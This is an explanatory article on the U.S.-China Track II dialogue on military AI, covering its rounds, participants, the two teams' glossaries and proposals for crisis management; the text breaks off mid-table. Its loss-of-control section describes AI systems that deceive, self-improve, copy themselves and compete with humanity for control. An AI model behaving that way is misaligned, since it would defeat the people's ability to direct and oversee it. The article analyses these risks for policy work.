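# The Brookings–Tsinghua Dialogue on AI and National Security

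## How the dialogue began, who takes part and how it works

The U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and National Security is a series of unofficial meetings at which American and Chinese experts discuss military and security uses of AI. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, runs it with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The first meeting was in October 2019, and there had been fourteen by February 2026. Brookings uses the title above, while CISS (2026) calls the same meetings a dialogue on AI and "international security".

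Diplomats call talks between governments Track I, and talks between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments Track II. R. David Edelman, a member of the U.S. team, said in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that Track II is attractive because participants can explore where the two countries' policies might overlap, while governments keep "total deniability" and can take up the ideas or ignore them.

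The dialogue is unofficial but has ties to both governments. Xiao and Zhu wrote in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (2024) that the two hosts invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. Some participants also work for state institutions. In 2024 a researcher from the U.S. National Defense University co-moderated a session, and for several years the Chinese project lead came from the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military.

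Confidence-building measures come up throughout the dialogue. These are steps, such as notification or an exchange of information, that lower the chance of one state misreading another without limiting anyone's weapons. For example, a state that announces a missile test in advance still fires the missile, but its rival is less likely to take the launch for an attack. Xiao and Zhu, both members of the Chinese team, described the teams' work on such measures for AI as exploratory, and said that falling trust and fierce technological competition had made the measures harder to establish.

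### Why the two sides started talking

On July 9, 2019, CISS ran a session on AI technology and governance at the World Peace Forum, a security conference that Tsinghua hosts in Beijing. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, moderated. Tom Stefanick of Brookings was one of the speakers. CISS reported that he thought AI was unlikely to change most military systems in the foreseeable future.

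At a public webinar in January 2025, Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), CISS deputy director Xiao Qian recalled that Brookings approached Fu after the session and asked whether the two countries could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round followed in October. Others at the webinar placed the beginning earlier. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue while at Brookings, dated it to "2018 or so". Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation funds it, traced it to a conversation he had with a senior leader, whom he did not name. The accounts are compatible, though the account of the approach to Fu relies on Xiao's memory.

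Meserole's main reason was fear of an arms race. In his account, when one state invests heavily in a technology with military uses, its rival responds by investing too, and the successive buildups can push both into a conflict that neither wanted. Talk of such a race was common in Washington and Beijing at the time. The AI program AlphaGo had recently beaten the best human players at the board game Go, which many people had considered one of the hardest tasks for a machine. Meserole and others reasoned that if AI was improving that fast, its use in high-risk fields deserved attention too. Yet the two governments had little trust in each other and hardly communicated on the subject.

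John Allen, then the president of Brookings, gave a further reason in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, a pair of essays (Fu and Allen, 2020). Most weapon systems that use AI were still immature. Allen argued that militaries would be much less willing to accept restraints once they had paid for these systems and written them into their plans. He contrasted this with cybersecurity, where serious debate began only after a global infrastructure existed and attackers had exploited it.

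Xiao Qian said the Chinese team similarly wanted a channel of communication, some mutual understanding and trust, and fewer misreadings. She also thought scholars should do preparatory work while governments were not yet ready to discuss the matter directly.

Meserole had a separate argument for keeping the dialogue to two countries. He said that constructive norms on nuclear weapons had first emerged bilaterally and then spread, and he hoped that norms on AI could do the same. He granted that AI differs from nuclear technology in many ways. One important difference, which Edelman named in 2026, is that no state has a monopoly on AI, which is largely a private-sector invention. An understanding between Washington and Beijing would therefore leave out many of the people who build the technology. The organizers have included some participants from industry. Michael Sellitto of the American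 AI company Anthropic moderated a session in Milan in 2023, according to CISS (2023), and spoke at the following year's meeting in Bali.

### The fourteen rounds

The early rounds dealt with weapons. *The Second Session of "China-US AI Security Dialogue" Held in Munich* (Huang, 2020) lists the topics discussed there: areas that should be off limits to AI weapons, human supervision, limits on training data, international norms, and proportionality, the rule that civilian harm from an attack must not be excessive relative to the military gain. The teams discussed the same topics online that autumn (CISS, 2020). According to CISS, they turned to definitions and hypothetical crises in October 2021, and the following spring they added standards for testing AI systems before deployment (CISS, 2022).

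The agenda in Milan included large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A year later, in Venice, the teams discussed catastrophic risks from advanced AI (CISS, 2024). CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) resulted from the next round, in Munich. Since then the experts have spent much of their time on loss of control, when people can no longer direct or oversee an AI system. In Dubai they discussed it alongside the threat from non-state actors and a framework for ranking AI risks (CISS, 2025).

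| Round | Date | Place | Main themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 23, 2019 | Beijing | Limits on AI-enabled weapons |
| 2 | February 14, 2020 | Munich | Off-limits areas, human supervision, training data, norms |
| 3 | Late October 2020 | Online | Same topics as round 2 |
| 4 | April 20, 2021 | Online | Undocumented |
| 5 | October 30, 2021 | Online | Definitions; five escalation scenarios |
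| 6 | April 7, 2022 | Online | Autonomous weapons, confidence-building measures, testing |
| 7 | Between April 2022 and August 2023 | Undocumented | Founding of a terminology working group |
| 8 | September 29, 2023 | Milan | Terminology; drone swarms and language models |
| 9 | February 2024 | Munich | First six glossary terms |
| 10 | June 16–17, 2024 | Bali | Terminology, government talks, crisis simulation |
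| 11 | October 7, 2024 | Venice | Advanced AI risks; disinformation |
| 12 | February 13–14, 2025 | Munich | Terms for AI risks |
| 13 | November 15–16, 2025 | Dubai | Risk tiers, loss of control, AI and nuclear weapons |
| 14 | February 11–12, 2026 | Munich | Loss of control, non-state actors, nuclear and biological security |

The dates of the third and seventh rounds are uncertain. CISS dated the third round to October 26–27 in its notice at the time, but to October 31 in later ones. No notice of the seventh round is known. CISS mentioned that round only as the one where the teams founded their terminology group, which first met on August 10, 2023, so the round must have taken place before then.

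No round after February 2026 is known. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a notice dated August 18, still gives the total as fourteen rounds. But its wording comes from a report dated June, so it is weak evidence about whether a round took place over the summer.

Xiao and Zhu write that the dialogue usually holds two rounds a year and that its in-person meetings take place in third countries. The only known exception to the latter is a 2019 meeting in Beijing. Four rounds have taken place in Munich in February, the month of the Munich Security Conference.

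### The participants and the funders

Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, led the dialogue at the start. Both spoke as chairpersons of the project at the sixth round, in April 2022, but neither appears in known accounts of later rounds. There is no record of when Allen left or whether Fu still has a role. CISS now has a different director, Da Wei, who spoke at the Dubai round.

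Colin Kahl, under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, is first recorded as a participant in Milan in September 2023. At the January 2025 webinar he said that he had headed the U.S. delegation for "the past couple of years". It is unclear who headed it between Allen and Kahl, but it may have been Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at Brookings and was the U.S. project lead in 2021 and 2022. His Chinese counterpart in those years was Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology, who had taken over from Li Bin, a Tsinghua professor of international relations. Hass has moderated sessions throughout the dialogue.

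Meserole spoke for the American side at the end of the Milan round and later left Brookings to run the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group focused on AI safety. Melanie Sisson, a Brookings fellow, moderated the Venice session on advanced AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war-gaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, designed many of the scenario exercises. Edelman, who directed a project on technology and national security at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spoke in Bali about the dialogue's next phase.

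Xiao Qian has taken part since the first round and closed the Venice meeting with Kahl. Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS, joined in September 2023 through the terminology group. Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies works on cyberspace governance and has played in the war games. Li Qiang, who heads a military law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, moderated the Bali session on official U.S.-China talks, and Sun Chenghao, another CISS fellow, gave one of the speeches there (CISS, 2024). Qi Haotian of Peking University wrote the essay on military AI in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection by the Chinese team (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

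Kahl has called the teams "consistent", but the published Chinese lists only partly support this. Three of the seven scholars Huang named in 2020 were still listed in CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). The overlap may be larger, because the 2024 list ends by mentioning "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Attendance has grown from more than 20 people at the fifth round to over 40 at the fourteenth.

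Private philanthropy pays for the meetings. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names the Berggruen Institute and Forrest's Minderoo Foundation as funders, and Fu and Allen listed both among the organizers of the first three rounds. In 2025 Kahl credited Minderoo alone, saying that the dialogue would not be possible without its support. Forrest himself wants armies to use AI to spare civilians, under the slogan "no harm to citizens". Kahl restated Brookings' commitment to independence when he introduced Forrest at the webinar.

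### How the meetings work

The teams kept their talks confidential until December 2020, when Fu and Allen lifted the confidentiality fourteen months after the first round, though Meserole remembered "a few years" passing before they published anything. The privacy was meant to take pressure off the participants so that they could speak more freely. Meserole thought it helped, as did dinners and side conversations. The teams had met in person twice before the pandemic forced them online, and he thought that knowing each other helped them keep the dialogue going.

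The trust he described was among the people in the room. Edelman said the two governments did not trust each other on these issues, and that the dialogue relied on mutual interest instead. Xiao Qian added that new sanctions made meetings harder to hold. Privacy also limits what outsiders can learn. CISS's notices list a round's topics and points of agreement, but rarely who disagreed with whom, so most of the evidence that these methods worked comes from the people who used them.

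Before the first rounds, the two sides also exchanged written memos. Meserole thought the most useful were those on AI's failure modes, the ways a system can go wrong. For instance, an attacker might corrupt the data a system learns from so that it mistakes a civilian target for a military one.

The memos addressed the danger that each country might believe the other does not understand how AI fails and is therefore building weapons without proper safeguards. Each would then have a reason to skip safeguards itself, so as not to fall behind. A memo that shows a sound grasp of the failures weakens that belief. Meserole said the memos had helped the participants argue against people who wanted to rush military AI into service. That is plausible, but the memos show only what experts know, and an army that understands a risk may still decide to take that risk.

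The teams next invented scenarios because, as Xiao and Zhu explained, real cases of military AI were scarce. The scenarios involved lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and language models advising commanders in battle. Schneider said that even simple hypotheticals got people to depart from their scripts. The first attempt included AI and nuclear use, which, to her surprise, the group was able to discuss.

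She wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had suffered the accident. Neither team could assume that an AI-enabled weapon that fired by mistake belonged to the other country, and both had to think about a mishap that neither would want. When the groups later met in person, they played scenarios as games instead of discussing them. Americans and Chinese were on the same team, trying to keep an AI-enabled mistake in a conventional war from escalating.

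Lu said the exercises had taught him how AI could quickly give commanders better information but also create uncertainty that leads to escalation. He recalled that nearly everyone insisted on keeping humans in control. The design of the exercises made that kind of agreement likely. Schneider acknowledged that games can also be about competition, and that hers were meant to identify dangers the two countries share. Agreement about an accident is therefore weak evidence of what either side would do with a weapon that worked as intended.

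The games also exposed disagreements and misperceptions, as did the choice of scenarios, which the Americans and the Chinese took turns proposing. Schneider said that writing a scenario forced a team to decide which dangers it most wanted to discuss and showed the other team what it feared. The two sides' proposals differed, and she thought the differences helped show where each side saw the greatest danger. She did not describe those differences at the webinar.

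## The two glossaries of AI terms

Early in the dialogue, the participants noticed that they had no shared definitions for the main AI terms. Kahl said at Brookings' webinar in January 2025 that this limited how precisely each team could understand the other's views. For example, an American and a Chinese expert might both support a limit on autonomous weapons but have different weapons in mind.

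Dong Ting ran into a similar problem when she joined in 2023. Everyone agreed on the need to manage the risks of AI, but it was unclear which risks they meant. Some were familiar cybersecurity problems that AI had made worse, and she wanted to know which risks were new.

The teams decided to write definitions, and each produced its own glossary. They worked from nearly the same list of terms, but neither had to accept the other's definitions. The Brookings Institution (2024) called the two texts "parallel glossaries" when it published the American one. Some of the people involved have nevertheless described the result as one agreed text. At the webinar, Forrest called it a "common glossary", and Kahl spoke of "a glossary" that the two teams had built together.

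China and the United States have not yet agreed on a joint glossary of AI terms, though some participants may have hoped for one. Xiao Qian said the teams took encouragement from a glossary of nuclear terms that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France published together in 2022, after what she described as ten years of difficult discussions. She asked why China and the United States could not do the same for AI if five nuclear powers could agree on such sensitive terms.

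### How the teams compiled them

The teams discussed their first six terms in Munich in February 2024. Brookings published the U.S. glossary on August 30 of that year. The Chinese team's glossary, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), came out the same month and has 26 numbered entries.

In the next stage, which was about risk, the teams proposed 20 terms in Munich in February 2025, and each side then defined nine of them, according to CISS. Brookings added the American definitions on March 15, and CISS released the Chinese ones a week later. The nine terms include catastrophic and existential risk, intentional and unintentional escalation, and strategic stability. Each side published a definition of "loss of control" on January 20, 2026. Li Qiang wrote the Chinese one, which is dated December 28 and appears in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial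 Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

Neither glossary is official. The U.S. team wrote that it did not present its definitions as authoritative and that government policy would supersede its text. CISS called its findings interim and credited them to a working group of fourteen people, including two scholars from the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels.

Both teams borrowed heavily from official documents. The Americans used the Defense Department's dictionary and directives, publications of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the final report of a national commission on AI. The Chinese used their military's dictionary, a military encyclopedia, national technical standards, and a working paper that their government submitted to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2022. Much of the first edition therefore repeats positions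 that were already public. It is useful because it shows, side by side, which official texts each team considered relevant. The teams wrote more of their own material where no official definition existed.

Both teams worked from the same list, so each also had to deal with terms that did not fit its own vocabulary. The Chinese team noted that the closest Chinese term to "chain of command" is "command relationship". Under "intelligent weapons", the American team gave only a definition of intelligence in unmanned systems.

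Some entries look the same but differ in scope. Both sides describe an unmanned system as an electro-mechanical system that performs missions with no human operator on board. The U.S. team excluded missiles, rockets and artillery, but the Chinese team did not. A limit on "unmanned systems" might therefore apply to a cruise missile under the Chinese glossary but not under the U.S. one.

### Autonomous weapons

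The U.S. team took its definition from the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that someone is watching and can override still counts if it can attack without that person's approval. The definition describes what a weapon can do, not whether the military may use it. The directive separately requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use.

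The Chinese team instead used its government's 2022 working paper, which proposes that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. Unacceptable weapons have five features: lethality, full autonomy, irreversibility, indiscriminate killing and evolution.

Suppose that an army sends an armed drone over a battlefield to look for enemy tanks. The drone picks its own targets and attacks them without asking anyone. An operator follows the flight and can recall it at any time, and its software does not change during the mission. The two definitions treat this drone differently:

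| Test | Does the drone meet it? |
|---|---|
| U.S. definition: selects and engages targets without further intervention | Yes |
| Chinese feature 1: lethality, meaning a payload sufficient to kill | Yes |
| Chinese feature 2: full autonomy, with no human intervention or control during the whole mission | No, because the operator can step in |
| Chinese feature 3: irreversibility, with no means of stopping it after activation | No, because the operator can recall it |
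| Chinese feature 4: indiscriminate killing, regardless of conditions and targets | No, because it attacks only tanks |
| Chinese feature 5: evolution, or learning that takes it beyond what people predicted | No |

The drone is an autonomous weapon under the U.S. definition, but it has only one of the five features of an unacceptable weapon under the Chinese one. It could even be "acceptable", a label for highly autonomous weapons that remain under human control, allow intervention at any time and comply with the law of war, including distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality. If both governments promised to give up autonomous weapons, American officials using the U.S. definition would include the drone, while Chinese officials who understood the promise to cover only unacceptable weapons would not.

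The unacceptable category is very narrow. The wording suggests that a weapon must have all five features, although the English text adds that the criteria are not limited to these. Few armies would want a weapon that they cannot stop and that kills regardless of its target, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a military would give up very little by accepting a ban. The Chinese government argued for a narrow ban because autonomy at one step of an attack does not necessarily make the attack indiscriminate, and because general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defense.

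The categories also leave a gap. A weapon that often mistakes buses for tanks, but that its operator can stop, fits neither one. It lacks some of the five features required to be unacceptable, and it is not acceptable because it cannot comply with the principle of distinction. The Chinese entry does not explain what states should do about such a weapon.

### Meaningful human control

Many proposals for limiting autonomous weapons require "meaningful human control". The U.S. team took its definition from a 2015 primer by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. It has three parts:

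- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the attack is lawful.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon for effective control, and its operators have proper training.

The Chinese team noted in its entry that the phrase is not an official military term and that scholars had developed it in their papers. The team understood it to mean that people must confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes, and must not rely only on sensors or an AI system.

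The American definition mainly concerns how well people understand the decision, while the Chinese one concerns when they make it. An operator who approves a strike every few seconds, with no time to examine the targets, might satisfy the Chinese definition but would not satisfy the American one, because the decisions would not be informed.

The imagined drone gives the opposite result. A commander who had studied the battlefield and knew what the drone would attack and how reliable it was could arguably meet all three American conditions at launch. But the drone fails the Chinese test because nobody confirms each strike. Yet the same drone could pass as "acceptable" under the Chinese entry on weapons. The two Chinese entries probably conflict because the Chinese team took the weapons entry from a government paper and wrote the one on human control itself.

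Another Chinese entry describes "target confirmation" as something the AI system does, including checking that the target is lawful. A person could still review the system's conclusion, but the entry does not require this.

The teams also defined control differently. In the Chinese glossary, "controllability" includes people's ability to suspend or terminate an AI system's operation. The U.S. team defined "AI controllability" as the ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decisions and output, and put the ability to deactivate it under a separate term, "AI governability". A joint promise to keep military AI "controllable" would clearly include the ability to shut it down under the Chinese definition, but less clearly under the American one.

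Dong used the term "meaningful human control" to illustrate the terminology group's purpose. She said the experts wanted to agree on a definition and also to understand how each country's technological traditions, security culture and view of risk had shaped its understanding of AI. The glossaries mostly give the definitions without the discussion behind them, so the participants probably learned more from the exercise than readers can.

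### Loss of control

The entry on loss of control is an exception, because Li explained how he arrived at his definition. He found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature and started from the ordinary meaning of control. From this he concluded that an AI system is out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

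The Brookings Institution defines the term as a situation in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". The U.S. team listed some possible causes: misalignment (a system pursuing goals other than those people intended) and a capability for deception, self-improvement and self-replication.

The American definition therefore treats misalignment as one way people might lose control, while Li's counts a system as already out of control when it departs from its intended objectives, even if someone can still switch it off. Suppose a program for routing military supplies starts sending fuel to the wrong bases, and a technician notices and shuts it down. This would be a loss of control under Li's definition but not the American one. If the two governments agreed to notify each other whenever they lost control of a military AI system, China might have many more incidents to report.

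Li also included a danger that the U.S. definition does not obviously cover. He quoted China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which warns that terrorists could use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and he listed this as a loss of control over knowledge and capabilities. Society would lose control over dangerous knowledge, even though the AI system might do exactly what its user wanted. American experts would more often call this misuse.

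The two sides are closer on the most extreme scenario. The same Chinese framework describes an AI system that suddenly becomes much more intelligent, acquires resources, copies itself, develops self-awareness and competes with humanity for control. Both texts include self-replication. The American definition does not mention self-awareness, which a system would not need to deceive people or copy itself.

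Li ended with an analogy from international law, which has two tests for deciding whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to organize, coordinate or plan its military actions. The stricter test, "effective control", requires proof that the state ordered the particular acts in question. Li suggested that lawyers could apply both tests to an AI system in place of the armed group.

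The army would have overall control of the imagined drone, because it supplied the drone and planned the mission. It would not have effective control over a given strike, because nobody ordered that strike. The analogy helps separate control over a mission from control over a single act. However, the legal tests are for deciding whether a state is responsible for what other people did, not whether it could have stopped them. An army might meet the test of overall control and still be unable to recall a drone after its radio link failed, which is the kind of problem Li's own definition addresses.

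### Catastrophic and existential risk

The U.S. team defined a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a country's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. It defined an existential risk by the same thresholds, applied to the whole world.

In a country of 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, 20% is 68 million. In China, with about 1.4 billion people, it is 280 million, and worldwide, with 8.2 billion, it is about 1.6 billion. An event that permanently harmed everyone in China and nobody elsewhere would affect about 17% of humanity. It would be catastrophic but, by the population test, not existential.

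An event can be "existential" here without causing extinction or even deaths, since a permanent injury is also permanent harm. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, uses a definition closer to common usage in the field. Its *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) defines an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", as extinction would. Humanity might recover from the loss of 1.6 billion people, in which case the event would meet the Brookings threshold but not the institute's.

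The infrastructure test is even looser because the U.S. team required the damage to be immediate but set no minimum duration. Under a literal reading, a failure that disabled half of the world's infrastructure for a day would be existential. The team probably did not intend this, but the exact percentages encourage readers to take the definition literally.

The team cited *How Much Is Enough?*, a book about American defense planning in the 1960s by the former Pentagon officials Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith. The Pentagon then used similar figures, a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, for the damage that U.S. nuclear forces had to be able to inflict to deter an attack. The thresholds thus come from nuclear deterrence and may not mark the point at which an AI disaster threatens humanity's survival.

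### Artificial general intelligence

The U.S. glossary has no entry for artificial general intelligence (AGI), although the teams have discussed it and had different expectations of it. Schneider described AGI as AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities, as opposed to AI for a narrow task such as guiding a missile. Hass, who moderated the webinar, had the impression that the Chinese participants were more skeptical that AGI would arrive soon, or at all.

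Lu, one of the skeptics, said he personally did not believe the current technical path would lead to AGI. He thought existing systems were good at generating text and images, and that larger models and more data would improve them, but not enough to reach AGI. He added that people tend to overestimate technological breakthroughs in the short term and underestimate them in the long term.

Dong saw both philosophical and practical reasons for the gap. She thought that Chinese tradition treats intelligence as something people gain through experience and never complete, whereas Western philosophy also allows for knowledge that goes beyond experience. This might make Americans more confident that AGI is achievable. The practical reason she gave was that Chinese start-ups need revenue quickly and so put AI into existing businesses, while American companies can fund long-term research from a more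 mature venture capital market.

The practical explanation is more convincing. If national philosophy were the main cause, there should be less disagreement within each country. But Xiao Qian said that Chinese scientists were having a "fierce debate" about AGI, with some convinced that it was coming. Dong herself said that many Chinese experts expected breakthroughs within about five years, and that their main doubt was whether large language models were the only route.

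In an essay in CISS's 2026 collection, Lu compared how the two countries pursue AGI. He called the American approach "model-centric", meaning that the government supports a few large companies that try to make their models as capable as possible. He wrote that China follows a "general-purpose infrastructure path", spreading computing power, data and AI applications through the economy without committing to one technical route. He thought the American approach could produce faster breakthroughs but might get locked into one technology, while the Chinese approach was more stable but harder to coordinate. He noted that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. A Chinese official who does not talk about AGI may therefore still be working toward the same capabilities.

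Schneider considered whether a system is really AGI a somewhat academic question. She was more concerned with when leaders would believe it was AGI, because they might then let it make decisions about war. If so, the difference between the two teams' expectations is itself a security concern, because one government might trust a system with a decision that the other still thought no machine could make.

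### Competition over definitions

Dong said at the webinar that the value of the terminology work was in understanding why the two sides define terms differently. The discussions created what she called "conceptual meeting points", where the experts could map how their perceptions of risk differed, even when wider talks between the countries had become difficult. Sometimes the experts found that they shared a concern but had worded it differently.

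Eight months later, Dong (2025) argued in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that countries were now competing over how to define AI risk. Nuclear weapons have measurable effects, such as blast and radiation, but nobody can prove whether AI's greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligent machines. Governments can therefore promote the definition that suits them.

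In Dong's account, the United States emphasizes existential risks from the most advanced models, which makes American companies both the source of the danger and necessary partners in controlling it. Europe emphasizes ethics and trustworthy AI, where it can use its experience as a regulator. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance. Dong wanted countries to accept that they see the risks differently and to try several models of governance instead of seeking a single framework. She did not dismiss the risks or the value of cooperation.

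The glossaries partly support her. The Chinese definition of unacceptable weapons comes from a negotiating document and would leave most autonomous weapons legal, which suits a country that is developing them. The American emphasis on deception and self-improvement also fits her description of a focus on advanced models. But the U.S. thresholds for existential risk do not fit that description, because they come from Cold War planning and apply to disasters of any origin.

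If Dong is right about competition, a definition may show what a government wants others to accept as well as what its experts believe. This matters most for the entries that the teams copied from government documents. Li's entry on loss of control also relies on a government framework, but it is probably better evidence of how a Chinese expert thinks because he set out his reasoning.

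## Proposals for reducing the risks of military AI

The two teams were making proposals for military AI well before they published any definitions. The first ones appeared in December 2020, in Fu Ying's and John Allen's essays on the opening three rounds. According to Fu and Allen, the teams had discussed four questions:

- Off-limits targets: whether AI-enabled weapons, in which AI performs some function, need new limits on what they may attack, and whether some areas should be free of them.
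- Proportionality and human oversight: how to keep such weapons from escalating a conflict by accident.
- Off-limits data: which data armies may use to train the weapons, and whether states should promise not to corrupt each other's training data.
- Norm-building: what China and the United States should do to develop international rules.

Both teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, including the principles of distinction and proportionality, and that the people who build and operate them should be properly trained and bear responsibility for compliance. They also agreed that the weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control" and that the experts should hold further dialogues about the risks.

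This was a modest start. Neither essay reports agreement to put any particular target or type of data off limits. The law of war already binds both countries, and the word "appropriate" lets each army decide how much oversight is enough. The part on responsibility is the most demanding because it covers engineers as well as the soldiers who use the weapon.

Fu did not expect a total ban on weapons that find and kill people by themselves. She argued that states would struggle to agree on one, that any negotiations would drag on, and that AI was developing so fast that its military use was "all but inevitable". She thought it more practical to hold the weapons to existing law. Yet she doubted that AI could reliably tell military from civilian targets or judge whether an attack was necessary and proportionate. If she was right, human commanders would have to make those judgments for her approach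 to work.

The Chinese side proposed grading weapons by autonomy to clarify what people must do at each level. Fu's example had five levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. The names resemble the scale engineers use for self-driving cars, but Fu did not define them. Weapons are also harder than cars to rank on a single scale, because different weapons may automate different functions. A patrol boat might steer itself but need a person's approval to fire, while a gun positioned by soldiers might fire by itself.

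By December 2021, experts had suggested several ways of grading military AI. Zhu Rongsheng (2021) wrote in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, a CISS report on the first five rounds, that these would generally prohibit machines that evolve by themselves and attack people autonomously, as well as the use of AI in nuclear weapons. The experts therefore seem to have agreed more on the extreme cases than on the levels in between. Chinese diplomats have since used similar language, calling for "tiered and categorized management" when China and the United States both declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI (Geopolitechs, *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*).

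### How a crisis might unfold

The 2020 essays did not explain which dangers governments should deal with first. Melanie Sisson took up that problem five years later in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint article with Colin Kahl, Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian. Sisson proposed a model of how a crisis develops, and the other three replied. The article probably came out around November 18, 2025, when CISS posted Xiao's reply (2025).

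Sisson's subject is the "AI-powered military crisis", a crisis between states that begins with the failure or the use of an AI-enabled military system. She divided it into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis can start with one of three kinds of technical failure:

- An identifiable error in the AI model, which engineers can trace.
- An unidentifiable error, either because nobody can see how the model reached its output or because the AI is malicious.
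- Unintentional distortion of a signal by something in nature, including in space.

It can also start with one of four ways governments use these systems. A state might disrupt another's systems, for instance by flooding them with false data, or destroy them with a cyber or physical attack. Either act can be intentional, or it can be accidental or unauthorized.

Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait, and one has an unmanned boat that can identify and fire on ships. A solar storm distorts the boat's sensor readings (initiation). The boat mistakes the other navy's supply ship for an attacker and fires (action). The ship sinks and 20 sailors die (effect). The other government sends armed drones to drive the patrol boats away (response). If one drone then mistakes a fishing boat for a patrol boat, its failure starts a second crisis within the first.

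The government that lost the ship saw the shots and the sinking but not the solar storm, so it cannot tell the accident from a deliberate attack. It must choose its response without knowing how the crisis started, and the other navy may not know yet either.

Sisson used "governance" for measures that make such a crisis less likely and "preparedness" for measures that limit the harm once it happens. Testing the boat's sensors against solar storms would be governance, while a plan for protecting civilian ships in the strait would be preparedness.

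### Which dangers to deal with first

Sisson thought that the two countries must first agree on a method for ranking the dangers. She described three:

- Risk, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its seriousness.
- Volume, which is the number of foreseeable scenarios in which a type of system could cause a crisis.
- Time, which is how close a system is to being ready for military use.

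The methods can rank the same dangers differently. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Imagined danger | Chance in a year | Seriousness | Chance × seriousness | Foreseeable scenarios | Years until ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol boat fires on the wrong ship | 10% | 20 | 2 (third) | 12 (second) | 0 (first) |
| Cyber weapon spreads to hospitals | 5% | 60 | 3 (second) | 30 (first) | 2 (second) |
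| Nuclear warning system gives a false alarm | 1% | 1,000 | 10 (first) | 4 (third) | 6 (third) |

Each method ranks a different danger first. The ranking by risk is also sensitive to the estimated probabilities. If the chance of a false nuclear alarm were 0.1% instead of 1%, that danger's score would fall from 10 to 1, and it would drop from first place to last. Sisson acknowledged that there is no accepted way to estimate these probabilities.

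The other methods avoid that problem but have their own. Nobody can foresee every scenario, and the count depends on how finely people divide them, so a collision at sea could be one scenario or ten. Forecasts of when a system will be ready need constant revision. Sisson added that governments could consider the severity of harm to civilians under any of the methods. She saw no basis for believing that one method would prevent more crises than another, but said that this uncertainty was no excuse for inaction.

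Sun was more willing to choose a criterion. He thought nearness to deployment was the most workable, but that it could miss an immature technology that suddenly became usable. He therefore proposed dealing first with systems that are nearly ready and monitoring the rest. With the invented numbers, the governments would start with the patrol boat and monitor the nuclear warning system.

Sun's approach would give officials something concrete to discuss, but the governments would begin with the weapons they were least willing to limit. This conflicts with Allen's reason for starting the dialogue early, which was that militaries resist restraints on systems they have already paid for.

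### Kahl's eight measures

Kahl agreed that the two countries should discuss priorities, but thought they would face a harder problem even if they agreed on a list. Research on past arms control suggests that states struggle to limit a technology when they cannot easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Kahl argued that AI has a "double-distinguishability problem". Software that can attack computer networks may be part of both civilian and military systems. Even among military systems, it is hard to tell a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not.

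Limits on military AI are harder to verify than limits on missile silos, which inspectors can count on satellite photographs. Two drones may look identical even if only one has AI software, and an army could install the software after an inspection. An inspection thorough enough to tell whether a drone has the software might also reveal the drone's weaknesses, so the country that owns it has good reason to refuse.

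Kahl therefore suggested eight "no-regrets" measures. They fall into four types, although he did not group them himself or assess what each side could check. The last one concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warnings and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons.

| Type | Measure | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
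| Shared terms | A classification of AI failures and incidents | The text |
| Shared terms | Definitions of dangerous actions, such as accidental destruction | The text |
| Exchange of information | Principles and documented processes for testing military AI, without the code | The documents, but not whether the army follows them |
| Exchange of information | Notice of peacetime exercises with AI-enabled systems, and a report on safety lessons afterward | Whether an announced exercise takes place, but not whether others secretly involve AI |
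| Crisis communication | Standard procedures for when an AI-enabled system has unintended effects | Whether the other side makes contact |
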